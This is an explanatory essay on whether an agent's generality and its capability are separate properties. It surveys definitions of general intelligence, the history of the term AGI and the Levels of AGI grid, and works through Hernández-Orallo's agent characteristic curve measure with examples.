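# Generality and intelligence: can an agent have one without the other?

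## What is the difference between a general agent and an intelligent one?

In psychology and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People, dogs and chess programs all qualify. Researchers rate agents by how intelligent they are and by how general they are, but the phrase "general intelligence" combines the two, as do most definitions. In one well-known statement, 52 experts described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning from experience. An agent could have some of these abilities without the rest. A chess program may beat every living person at chess but be unable to play draughts. A family dog learns the household's routines, the road and the sound of a particular car, but never solves a problem that a person would find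 hard. Nobody can settle whether intelligence and generality vary independently without first defining both words.

### Exploring and remembering

One informal essay defines a general agent by what it does when it gets stuck. The agent first uses its past observations to try to reach its goal. If that fails, it disturbs its surroundings more or less at random until something new happens, then adds the useful surprise to its tools for next time. Otherwise it dies, or it resets its motivations and carries on. The essay uses an ant, a dog and a human as examples.

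An ant in a smooth bowl tries every path away from the spot where its chemical senses register a trap, then random combinations of movements, until it gets out or tires. If it escapes, the ant itself keeps no record. The record is the scent it leaves behind, which makes other ants from the nest avoid the place. So the ant explores, but it does not remember. The nest does somewhat better, since the scent changes what its members do. The author still denies that the nest is a generalist, because a colony's inherited behaviour changes only as fast as its DNA, far too slowly for ants to learn to turn a door knob. (Real ants do learn, foraging routes especially, so the case works better as a picture of exploration without memory than as entomology.)

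The dog's owner is behind a closed door. The dog has seen the door open before, so it pushes and scratches. If a paw happens to catch the handle and the door opens, the dog will paw at the handle next time, even if it doesn't understand how latches work. This meets the definition: a goal, a failed attempt, some undirected effort, a lucky result and a lasting change in behaviour.

A person in the dog's position goes through the same sequence with far more material. They compare the door with others they have known, try to pick the lock, and finally throw objects or themselves at it. Most of that material came from other people, and the author concludes that humans are not intelligent at all, only very effective generalists who carry intelligent tools. People 100,000 years ago had nearly the same brains as we do but did little that we would recognise as clever. Whole civilizations did without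 the wheel, though it is obvious to any two-year-old with a toy car. The author estimates that 99.99% of us would never have thought of a cup without seeing one.

That last figure comes with no evidence. The conclusion also depends on oddly crediting a solved problem only to whoever invented the method, and not to the person who learned and applied it. By ordinary standards, an engineer who uses calculus to keep a bridge standing has solved a hard problem, even though Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. The argument does support the more modest claim that a strong learner with little around it to learn from may end up able to do little.

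The definition also omits an option between repeating what worked before and acting at random, which is to work out what an untried action would do before trying it. Someone who has seen both a beehive and a beaver's dam can imagine a dam with honeycomb bracing inside, though no accident ever produced one. Such planning requires a world model, an agent's internal means of predicting the results of its actions. In the definition, the generalist has such a model but uses it for little beyond recall.

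The essay gives a formula in something like programming notation. Read generously, it describes a loop in which the agent keeps its model if the environment does what the model predicted, and otherwise adds the outcome of a random action to the model. The formula is too sketchy to serve as a working definition. One of its symbols is undefined, so a reader cannot tell whether the formula includes the agent's goal. The loop requires predictions to match observations exactly, which no agent in a noisy world would achieve. It also provides no way to tell whether one agent is more general than another.

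### Capability, breadth and general-purpose learning

Much of the confusion clears once three properties have separate names.

"Intelligence", in its narrower sense, means capability, which is the difficulty of the problems an agent can solve. A watchmaker who can rebuild a movement that every other workshop in town failed to fix is highly capable, regardless of how well she cooks.

An agent's breadth is the range of kinds of task it can already do, up to some level of difficulty. A handyman who can hang a door, clear a drain and patch plaster, none of it to a specialist's standard, has breadth. Nobody can do every kind of task at every level, so a claim to breadth means little without a stated level of difficulty.

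General-purpose learning is the ability to use past observations to become competent in situations the agent was not prepared for. Someone who moves to a country whose language she does not speak might barely be able to buy bread on her first day, but a year later have a job and a lease and argue with her neighbours in their language. She had almost no breadth in the new setting when she arrived, but she already had the ability to learn.

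"Generality" can mean breadth or general-purpose learning, so two people can agree that a system is general and mean different things. The ant, the dog and the locked-out human all illustrate general-purpose learning. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI developer Peter Voss (2002) also argued that a generally intelligent system is distinguished by its ability to acquire knowledge and skills, however few it has to begin with. He put adaptability on a continuum from hard-wired responses, through the flexibility of a dog, to human learning. Yet he also defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, with greater intelligence coping with "more complex and novel situations". This definition combines capability (coping with complexity) and learning (coping with novelty), even though Voss was careful about the distinction elsewhere.

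Most talk of "general AI" is about breadth. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* sets specialised systems apart, such as the models that drive cars, because they show intelligence only within their own domains. Most attempts to measure progress also count domains. Fortune (2026) described one by a team that was led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The team divided general intelligence into ten areas, following a leading psychological model of human abilities, and scored AI systems across them. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the most capable system the team tested and scored 57%. Such a score mainly measures what a system can do at the time of the test. Even a high score would not show how well the system would do at something the test didn't cover.

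Practical tests for general AI tend not to separate breadth from learning. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists several. In the coffee test, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot college student test, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and earn a degree. Taking classes is meant for learning, but a machine that arrived with the whole curriculum already in memory would also graduate, and its degree would not distinguish it from a machine that started out ignorant and studied.

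### The learner and the thing it produces

Learning brings a complication of its own, because a learning procedure and the agent that comes out of it can differ in generality.

In the late 1950s R. M. Friedberg devised a very general learner. It represented behaviour as a computer program, altered the program at random and tested the result, so in principle it could learn to do anything a computer can do. John McCarthy reported in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that it learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. He explained that a program can represent any behaviour, but a small improvement in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the program's text. A learner that makes small random changes to the text therefore has little chance of getting from a nearly right program to a right one. Herbert Simon showed that Friedberg's way of protecting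 instructions that had featured in successful runs did worse than testing each program thoroughly and scrapping any that was not perfect. Friedberg's learner is evidence against defining generality as random trial plus memory, because it had both and became competent at almost nothing.

A general procedure can also succeed and still produce something narrow. Natural selection has fitted creatures to nearly every habitat on Earth, but one of its products is an ant that cannot learn about door knobs. Machine learning often does the same. Engineers can apply one training method to board games, faces or speech and get a narrow system each time. A narrow system is competent only within a small cognitive domain, which is the set of situations an agent can represent and act in. For a Go program, that domain is stones on a grid. The program could not disrupt a human opponent's sleep by phoning at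 midnight before the match, because it cannot represent telephones or sleep. Voss complained in 2002 that many AI systems did all their learning in one batch and often could not adapt afterwards without retraining. Whether such a system is general depends on whether the question is about the method that trained it or the program now running.

### The g factor

Psychologists also use the word "general" in another sense, which causes confusion. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For instance, pupils' results in French and English correlated at 0.67, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. From the whole table of such correlations he extracted a single statistical factor, now called the g factor, which correlated with French at 0.88, more closely than English did. IQ tests aim to measure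 it. But g summarises how people in a population differ and does not measure how general any one of them is. If everyone alive were an exact copy of one versatile person, there would be no differences to correlate and no g to extract, though each copy would be as versatile as the original. Test designers also commonly drop questions that everybody gets right, because these do not separate one person from another. This further hides individual breadth, since an agent that can answer all the easy questions shows its breadth on just those questions.

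### How AI came by the word

AI researchers wanted generality almost from the start. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with J. C. Shaw, proposed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it. The textbook chapter *GPS* describes the ambition as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description. Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think". To use GPS, a person had to restate the problem as one of turning a starting expression into a target expression by permitted rules. The program then worked through goals and subgoals to search for a sequence of rules that would do this. The method suited proofs in logic well.

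GPS was an attempt at generality through a single method meant to work in every domain. McCarthy credited it as the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the particular subject matter, but judged it a failure as a general problem solver. He argued that most problems do not come as expressions to transform, and that most of the knowledge people use to solve them cannot be written as rules for transforming expressions. One might add that whoever wrote the "suitable description" had already done much of the thinking. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly focused on the inflexibilities that kept these early programs from growing into a general theory of mind, and spent his last decade on a successor called Soar.

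McCarthy gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality but then could not get his thoughts into satisfactory written form. When he tried again in 1986, for the article that appeared the next year, he called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He complained that adding a small idea to a program often meant rewriting it from the data structures up, and that nobody knew how to build a store of common sense that any program could use. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. McCarthy wanted facts in a form that did not fix their use in advance. A program given the fact that colliding objects make a noise should be able to use it to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to conclude from a silence that two cars did not hit each other. On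 this view, breadth comes from knowledge that a program can reuse, and learning is a separate matter.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about weapons by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He used it for AI that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition includes something of all three properties, but his argument depends on breadth. He worried about a machine that could replace people at everything from running a mine to planning a battle, so that a war economy could run without them.

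Hardly anyone noticed the first use of "artificial general intelligence", and the phrase spread from a second source. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The announcement of Voss's essay, which was written as a chapter for that book, uses both names. Goertzel had reasons to avoid the existing term "strong AI", because it implied that a program like the chess champion Deep Blue was weak and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

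Goertzel saw the new name's echo of the g factor as one of its strengths. That is debatable, since g compares people with one another and the name was supposed to describe something a single machine could have. He was less happy with the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He held that systems can still be more or less general, and *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) proposed a measure of an agent's generality alongside measures of its intelligence.

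## Can generality and intelligence vary independently?

Goertzel wanted to measure an agent's generality alongside its intelligence, which makes sense only if the two are different quantities. Different quantities may still rise and fall together, but these two need not, according to an informal argument from July 2022, because any level of intelligence can go with any level of generality. This claim is modelled on the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on the goals it can have. Nobody seemed to have stated a similar thesis about narrow and general agents before.

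"Intelligence" here means capability. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but narrow. Humans are both highly capable and highly general. Insects have little capability but, the author says, are highly general. The author considers chimpanzees less intelligent than humans but hardly less general, and thinks they differ from humans in much the same way as an early internal version of AlphaGo differed from the finished program, which played the same game better.

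The case for calling animals general depends on their cognitive domain, which is the physical world rather than a board like AlphaGo's. For hundreds of millions of years, animals had to survive in noisy, changing surroundings while competing with one another, and the author infers that natural selection worked against narrow specialists. That inference is too strong, since many specialists survive, including koalas, which eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves. An animal can also live in the physical world without being able to represent much of it. Male jewel beetles, for example, try to mate with beer bottles. An insect may act in the same world as a person and still have little breadth and little ability to learn, so the example of animals supports the thesis only if generality means something looser than breadth or the ability to learn.

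The author also challenges anyone who denies the thesis to explain how "narrow or general" differs from "low or high intelligence". This is easy to meet, because two properties can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are.

### What "independent" could mean

The thesis might mean only that every combination of capability and generality is possible in principle. One clear example of each combination would prove this, even if such agents were rare or expensive.

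Statistical independence is a stronger claim. It means that within some population of agents, knowing how general an agent is doesn't help you predict how capable it is. Suppose that out of 100 agents, 40 are both general and capable, 40 are neither, 10 are capable but narrow, and 10 are general but weak. Every combination exists, but 80% of the general agents are capable, compared with 20% of the narrow ones, and the correlation is 0.6.

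One commenter on the 2022 argument proposed asking how strongly generality and intelligence are correlated instead of asking a yes-or-no question. That is an improvement, but the answer depends on which agents are included. Adding 60 strong chess programs to the 100 agents above lowers the correlation to 0.16. So a correlation among people is weak evidence about the correlation among AI systems, and vice versa.

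Engineers care about a separate question, whether they can increase one property without losing some of the other. Friedberg's learner, for instance, was general in principle but nearly useless in practice. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* describes full generality as requiring too many resources to be practical, and as one end of a trade-off curve with different designs at different points along it. A specialised system can exploit patterns that recur in its domain, while a general one has to cope when those patterns are absent. On this view, the slope of the curve will determine whether there will be a few general systems or many specialised ones.

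A trade-off between generality and capability is compatible with a positive correlation between them. A household on a fixed income that spends more on its house has less left for its car. Across a town, though, people with bigger houses tend to have better cars, because some households have more money. In the same way, greater generality may reduce capability for a given amount of computing power or brain tissue, while agents with more of these resources have more of both.

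### Zero capability, and intelligence as a product

Another commenter objected that if any combination of generality and capability is possible, there should be an agent with enormous generality and zero capability. But an agent that can do nothing cannot do many kinds of thing, so its generality must also be zero. The author conceded that perfect orthogonality is not plausible and claimed only that the two could still be largely orthogonal. The concession is minor, because agents with the same nonzero capability could still differ greatly in generality, just as two libraries of 10,000 books can differ greatly in how many subjects they cover.

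The same commenter's example of a chicken is more troublesome. The commenter used random action as the baseline for performance and concluded that chickens fall below it on most tasks. For example, a robot arm that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube at random would almost certainly solve it if it ran for long enough, and a chicken would probably do worse. But a robot arm moving at random would do very badly at finding grain or a safe place to roost, so how general a chicken seems depends on which tasks are counted.

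Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, made a suggestion about the word "intelligence" itself. In ordinary use, he proposed, it means the product of the two properties:

intelligence (ordinary sense) = generality × capability

This explains why many people hesitate to call a Go program intelligent, however well it plays. Its generality is close to zero, so the product of generality and capability is small. Intelligence in this sense cannot be independent of generality, because doubling an agent's generality while its capability stays fixed doubles its intelligence. The thesis accepts this but notes that capability might still be independent of generality.

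Barnett's formula also shows how two people could disagree about whether intelligence and generality are related only because they define intelligence differently. Suppose that generality and capability were independent in some population and varied by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, their product would still correlate with generality at about 0.71 (1 divided by the square root of 2), because generality is one of its factors. Someone who used "intelligence" to mean the product would find that it correlates with generality, while someone who used it to mean capability would find no correlation, and both would be right. The formula shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because multiplication requires scales with a true zero, and neither property has an agreed scale of that kind.

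### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), mostly from Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known scheme with an axis for each property in *Position*. Their "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is a grid of performance against generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits the grid with making generality an explicit axis instead of assuming it. The example systems below date from September 2023.

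| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
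| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did one job better than the world's top scientists. The ChatGPT of 2023 did a wide range of jobs, most of them at the "emerging" level. These examples are good evidence that capability and breadth can vary separately in principle. Developers had not yet built systems with some other combinations of the two, but that does not show such systems are impossible.

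Performance and generality are less separate than the grid makes them look. Morris and colleagues define performance as how a system compares with people at a task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. A system's generality therefore depends on the level chosen, and changing the level can change which of two systems is more general. Suppose one system does better than 60% of skilled adults at all ten tasks in a set, while another does better than 95% of them at four of the tasks but only 20% at the other six. If the chosen level is the 50th percentile, the first system covers ten tasks and the second covers four. If it is the 90th percentile, the first covers none and the second still covers four.

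The general column also requires a system to handle tasks like learning new skills, so it combines breadth with general-purpose learning. Morris and colleagues also expect one axis to affect the other. They think that once a system can learn new skills, it may reach the next level faster. They also think a superhuman system may cover a wider range than any lesser one because it could do things people cannot, such as communicating with animals. They leave open which tasks should count, what share a system must master, and whether some should be compulsory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid by proposing a taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that existing tests still miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

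The grid's two columns are also a rather coarse measure of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue that generality comes in degrees, and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this as a criticism of the grid. Their scale runs from G.0 (no ability in any domain) through G.1 (a single speciality) and G.2 (a family of related tasks, such as board games) up to G.5 (the whole of human cognitive work). AlphaGo gets G.1. They also rate agents on autonomy, effect on their surroundings and goal complexity, and AlphaGo scores low on goal complexity because it pursues a single aim. None of the four ratings measures how well AlphaGo plays Go, which it does better than almost anyone alive, so even a finer scale of generality needs a separate measure of capability alongside it.

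Some test designers declare the axes independent from the start. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for agents that operate computers, crosses five levels of automation with three scopes of generalisation and calls the two dimensions "orthogonal". This way of reporting results is useful because it keeps a strong specialist and a weak all-rounder from getting the same score, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be systems at every combination of level and scope. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the paper behind the ten-area test of GPT-5, starts from versatility and proficiency but then combines them into one percentage, which loses the distinction.

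The capability axis also has critics. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators of language models should focus on generality instead of intelligence, because the concept of intelligence has no stable definition and does not predict how well a model will summarise a document or write code. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to placing minds on any single line, because AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an older post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, suggests that the concept may be too simple because it reduces a mind's abilities in many domains to the one statement that it is intelligent. If these critics are right, an agent's capability has to be specified for each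 domain, and the graph of 2022 needs many capability axes instead of one.

### Are humans more general than chimpanzees?

The LessWrong wiki entry *General intelligence* contradicts the 2022 argument about chimpanzees. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, but humans can learn a far greater variety of things. Nobody is born knowing how to engineer a skyscraper or work out special relativity. The entry calls this wide capacity to learn general intelligence and treats it as the main difference between humans and chimpanzees.

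Their explanation is that very different tasks depend on some of the same underlying abilities. To an ancient Greek, steering a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear would have looked like unrelated skills. Someone who knows about the brain can see that all three need real-time control of movement with constant correction of errors. If many tasks overlap like this, improving a shared ability will make an agent better at all the tasks that use it, which is a reason to expect capability and generality to rise together.

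How much generality and intelligence rise together depends on how much of the same work different tasks require. A program that can drive blue cars can also drive red ones unless its makers deliberately prevent it. At the other extreme, superhuman Go turned out to need no general intelligence, contrary to some serious predictions. Most pairs of skills that people care about lie somewhere between. According to the wiki, intuition tends to underestimate the overlap because the differences between tasks are easier to see. That may be right, but a bias in intuition is weak evidence about any particular pair of tasks.

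The wiki entry also contains an extreme case of narrow success. Someone could run a long random string through a secure hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and then build a small agent that stores the original string. The agent could identify the string that produced the hash, something no superintelligence could work out. A sensible definition of capability has to measure difficulty for an agent that does not start out with the answer, because otherwise this lookup table would count as having solved one of the hardest problems in the world.

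*General intelligence* disagrees with the 2022 thesis about how generality and intelligence go together in existing minds, but agrees with it about what is possible. Evolution gave humans specialized adaptations for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another, in addition to whatever makes them general. A mind without those adaptations might be weaker than a human one overall and still learn far more kinds of thing than a chimpanzee can. The article therefore warns against treating "AGI" as another name for "human-level AI".

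Part of that disagreement is about what "generality" means. Chimpanzees and humans both act in the physical world, so they are about equally general if generality is judged by the size of that world, but not if it is judged by what they can learn. A more substantial difficulty, which the thesis's proponent admitted, is that only humans build up knowledge over generations through language. If this counts as a higher kind of generality, humans are much more general than other animals after all. The proponent also allowed that some kinds of generality may not work below a certain level of intelligence, which would leave a region of the graph empty well beyond the edge where capability is zero.

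In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their book on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that the concept is meaningful and tie it to learning. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but humans, with no instinct for it, have learned to build machines that outdo both. Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess, while successors to AlphaGo's methods mastered Go, chess and Atari games but still couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

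Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to the hardware store, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her regular routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and is better able to avoid rush-hour traffic or design a street layout for another town. The example counts against generality and intelligence being fully independent in practice, because Beth's way of learning gives her more breadth and lets her solve harder problems than Alice can.

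They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They define it informally as the ability to predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, despite a wider range of complicated challenges. The second half of this definition is about difficulty, so it includes some capability even though it was written to capture generality alone.

### Generality as all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with no degrees in between. He compares general intelligence first to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough memory and time. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot carry out some of those computations, however much memory and time it has. His second comparison is to probability theory.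 A few simple requirements for sound reasoning from limited information lead to a single set of rules, and there may likewise be only one way to be generally intelligent.

Ruthenis thinks humans have crossed this threshold. He says people can model any mathematical object and handle complicated ones by grouping their parts, as when they treat a series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. When an object is too complex to hold in mind, they can use pen and paper. He regards any remaining limits as quantitative. He argues that any agent in a world too big to fit inside its mind would need the same ability, because it can never know in advance what kinds of objects it will have to understand.

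The analogy with Turing-completeness is too weak to support his claim. An ordinary office computer is Turing-complete, up to the limits of its memory, but does nothing clever until someone programs it. The condition "given enough time" also leaves out most of what separates a strong mind from a weak one.

Even on this view, capability can vary among general minds. The general part of a mind may have little computing power, run only occasionally, be overridden by instinct or lack practice. Ruthenis's example is early humans, who had modern brains long before they had civilizations. He therefore accepts that a "weak" AGI could exist, but expects its makers to have great trouble noticing it because specialised routines would still produce most of its behaviour. In effect, he treats generality as either present or absent. Capability can vary in both cases, and he predicts that it will jump at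 some point after a mind becomes general.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a system can make new routines or only use the ones it has. If someone tells a language model that the nonsense word "vulpnftj" equals −1, the model can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. Ruthenis, writing about the models of 2023, thought the model was filling in a blank in an existing routine and had no means of making new ones. He admitted that such models had so many routines that it was very difficult to find a problem outside them. That leaves few problems that could distinguish the two kinds of system, so it is unclear what observation would count against his view.

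One commenter asked him where the threshold was supposed to be. If it is in the basic architecture, combining a memory with a simple control mechanism is enough to cross it, and both animals and computers did so long ago. If it is in the algorithm, researchers already have several general-purpose ones, including the General Problem Solver, and all are simple and inefficient. The commenter thought an agent's power came instead from its content, meaning the concepts, rules of thumb and models of the world it has accumulated. On this view, humans pulled ahead of other animals gradually, without crossing a threshold, because language and culture let them accumulate better content.

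Ruthenis replied that he meant more than Turing-completeness. He meant a way of planning that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. In his example, you forget tic-tac-toe, hear the rules again, and have an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. He says you would win easily, partly by playing practice games in your head, but also by seeing straight away from the rules that the centre square is valuable. An animal that tastes a new fruit learns in one step what it is and whether to eat it. On his account, the animal could do nothing with a concept that arrived without such experience.

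The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few lines of code that search every possible continuation will also play tic-tac-toe well from the rules alone. A programmer has to supply the rules in a suitable form, as with the General Problem Solver, but the person in the story also starts with the ideas of a turn, a line and an opponent. The commenter made a related point that animals also form abstractions and plan with them, and that nobody can explain the rules of a game to a creature without language. Ruthenis answered that if language needed no special ability, many more species should have a culture like that of early humans. This is a fair objection, but the lack of such species could have other causes, and a single success among all the animals is little evidence.

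Neither persuaded the other, but their views lead to different predictions. If the commenter is right, giving more knowledge to a system that plans in familiar ways should gradually widen its range. If Ruthenis is right, no amount of knowledge will be enough until the system acquires the missing way of planning, and its abilities should then grow sharply across many domains at once.

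## How can breadth be measured apart from capability?

Ruthenis and his critic disagree about whether an agent's breadth grows gradually or all at once. Testing this would require a measure of breadth that doesn't rise automatically whenever the agent gets better at what it already does. The "Levels of AGI" grid doesn't provide one, since a system's breadth there depends on which level of performance the user picks first.

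One obvious candidate for a measure of breadth is how even an agent's scores are. A pupil who gets 60% in every subject seems more of a generalist than one who gets 100% in half of them and 20% in the rest, although both average 60%. Statisticians usually measure unevenness by the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so a low variance might be a sign of breadth.

### Why the variance of the scores fails

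In *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2019) found several faults in this measure. One is that the variance depends on the size of the scores. Suppose an agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks. Doubling its scores to 6, 6, 4 and 6 keeps the pattern the same but makes the variance four times as large. Dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean solves that problem, but only on scales with a true zero. In a game with negative points, the result would depend on where the designer put the zero.

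Variance is a worse measure of breadth when items are pass/fail, because it then depends only on the mean. If an agent solves a fraction p of the items, the variance is p(1 − p), whichever items they were. An agent that solves 90% of a test has a variance of 0.09 whether its failures are scattered over every subject or all fall in one subject that it cannot do at all. The variance is also zero both for an agent that solves everything and for one that solves nothing.

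The variance also doesn't account for how hard the items are. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) imagine two agents that each solve 15 of 24 items, which are divided into six tasks of four. The first agent solves at least one item in every task, and the variance of its task scores is only 0.016. The second solves none in two of the tasks, and its variance is 0.203. But the first agent fails every item on one topic that appears throughout the test, while the second solves the easy items and misses the hard ones. The variance makes the first look more general because it doesn't separate failures on easy items, which reveal gaps in breadth, from failures on hard ones, which only show limited capability.

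### The agent characteristic curve

Hernández-Orallo had been working for some years on a different measure that follows from this idea. An early version is in Hernández-Orallo (2018), *I.G.*, a set of notes for colleagues. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, presented it as an addition to item response theory, a standard method for analysing tests. The common form of that theory describes each item by its difficulty and its discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones), but each test-taker by ability alone. They added generality as the test-taker's counterpart to discrimination.

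The 2021 version starts from an agent characteristic curve, which plots an agent's success rate against item difficulty. A fully general agent solves every item up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so its curve looks like a step. Real curves are less regular, and the measures describe how high they reach and how far they depart from a step.

Write h for difficulty and ψ(h) for the agent's success rate on items of difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

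capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 6 has a capability of 6. Unlike an ordinary average score, area doesn't depend on how many items of each difficulty the test contains.

The next quantity, M, weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by capability gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. For the agent that solves everything up to 6, those difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 6, so the average is 3, half its capability. Another agent with a capability of 6 that fails some of these tasks must solve harder ones instead, so its average is above 3. Twice the average difficulty, minus the capability, is therefore zero for a perfect step and positive for any other pattern of successes.

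Hernández-Orallo and colleagues multiply this difference by the capability, which gives the square of the spread:

spread² = 2M − capability²

generality = 1 / spread

Because of the multiplication, spread stays the same when an agent's whole curve moves to the right, so the agent can become more capable without becoming less general. Taking the square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty.

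The result is more intuitive if we suppose that an agent has a breaking point, a difficulty at which it starts to fail, and that this point varies from item to item. The agent's capability is its average breaking point. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if the breaking points follow a bell curve, the spread is their standard deviation.

### Four agents

Suppose four agents take a test whose items range in difficulty from 0 to 10. The journeyman solves every item up to difficulty 5. The coin-tosser gets half the items right at every difficulty. The savant solves only the items above 5. The novice solves every item up to 2.

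| Agent | Capability | M | Spread² | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journeyman | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Coin-tosser | 5 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Savant | 5 | 37.5 | 50 | 7.1 | −1 |
| Novice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The journeyman, the coin-tosser and the savant would all get the same mark in an ordinary exam, with the same variance in their pass/fail results, but their spreads differ. The novice is weak but as general as an agent can be, so by this measure generality does not require strength.

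The last column is a rescaled version of the measure. Rescaling helps because the reciprocal of spread is infinite for any perfect step, and because the largest possible spread depends on the agent's capability and on the length of the difficulty scale. For an agent with capability c on a scale from 0 to q, a flat curve gives a squared spread of c(q − c), and the worst possible curve, where the agent solves only the hardest items, gives twice that. Measuring the agent's squared spread against these two values gives

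normalised generality = 1 − spread² / (c(q − c))

which runs from +1 for a step, through 0 for a flat curve, to −1 for a savant. The paper's own formula puts a square root around the ratio from which this comes. That must be a slip or an unexplained shorthand, because the ratio is negative for every agent below the flat-curve value, including any perfect generalist, and a negative number has no real square root. Without the root, the formula gives the range that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe.

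Generality in this sense makes agents predictable. If two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. The savant is more capable than the novice but fails every item the novice can do, so its success on hard problems would mislead anyone who expected it to solve easy ones too.

Generality may also be an efficient use of limited brain tissue. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that an animal with little of it does better to handle two easy situations than one hard one, provided that all of them are equally common and equally rewarding. That condition does not hold for a specialist such as the koala.

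### People, programs, monkeys and rats

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then applied the measures to a varied set of tests, most from earlier studies and some new.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes, each a lattice of paths with yellow dots on it. To succeed, a person had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. Difficulty came from features of the maze itself, such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. Capability and normalised generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. The researchers suggest that these people used a strategy that suited some mazes and not others, such as always grabbing the nearest dots or staying near the middle.

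The correlation of 0.03 is the paper's clearest evidence that generality and capability can vary separately in a large group, but 23 pass/fail items are few for describing the shape of one person's curve. A few careless mistakes on easy mazes would considerably lower a person's measured generality. Such random errors also pull the correlation towards zero, so the true relationship may be stronger than 0.03.

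A test using letter series, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters or fills a gap in one, gave a different result. Forty-eight people and 12 computer programs took it. The difficulty of each series combined the length of the shortest program that could produce it with the time that program would need to run, so it did not depend on how people performed. Among the people, the correlation between capability and breadth was 0.36, meaning that those who could solve harder series also tended to fail fewer of the easier ones.

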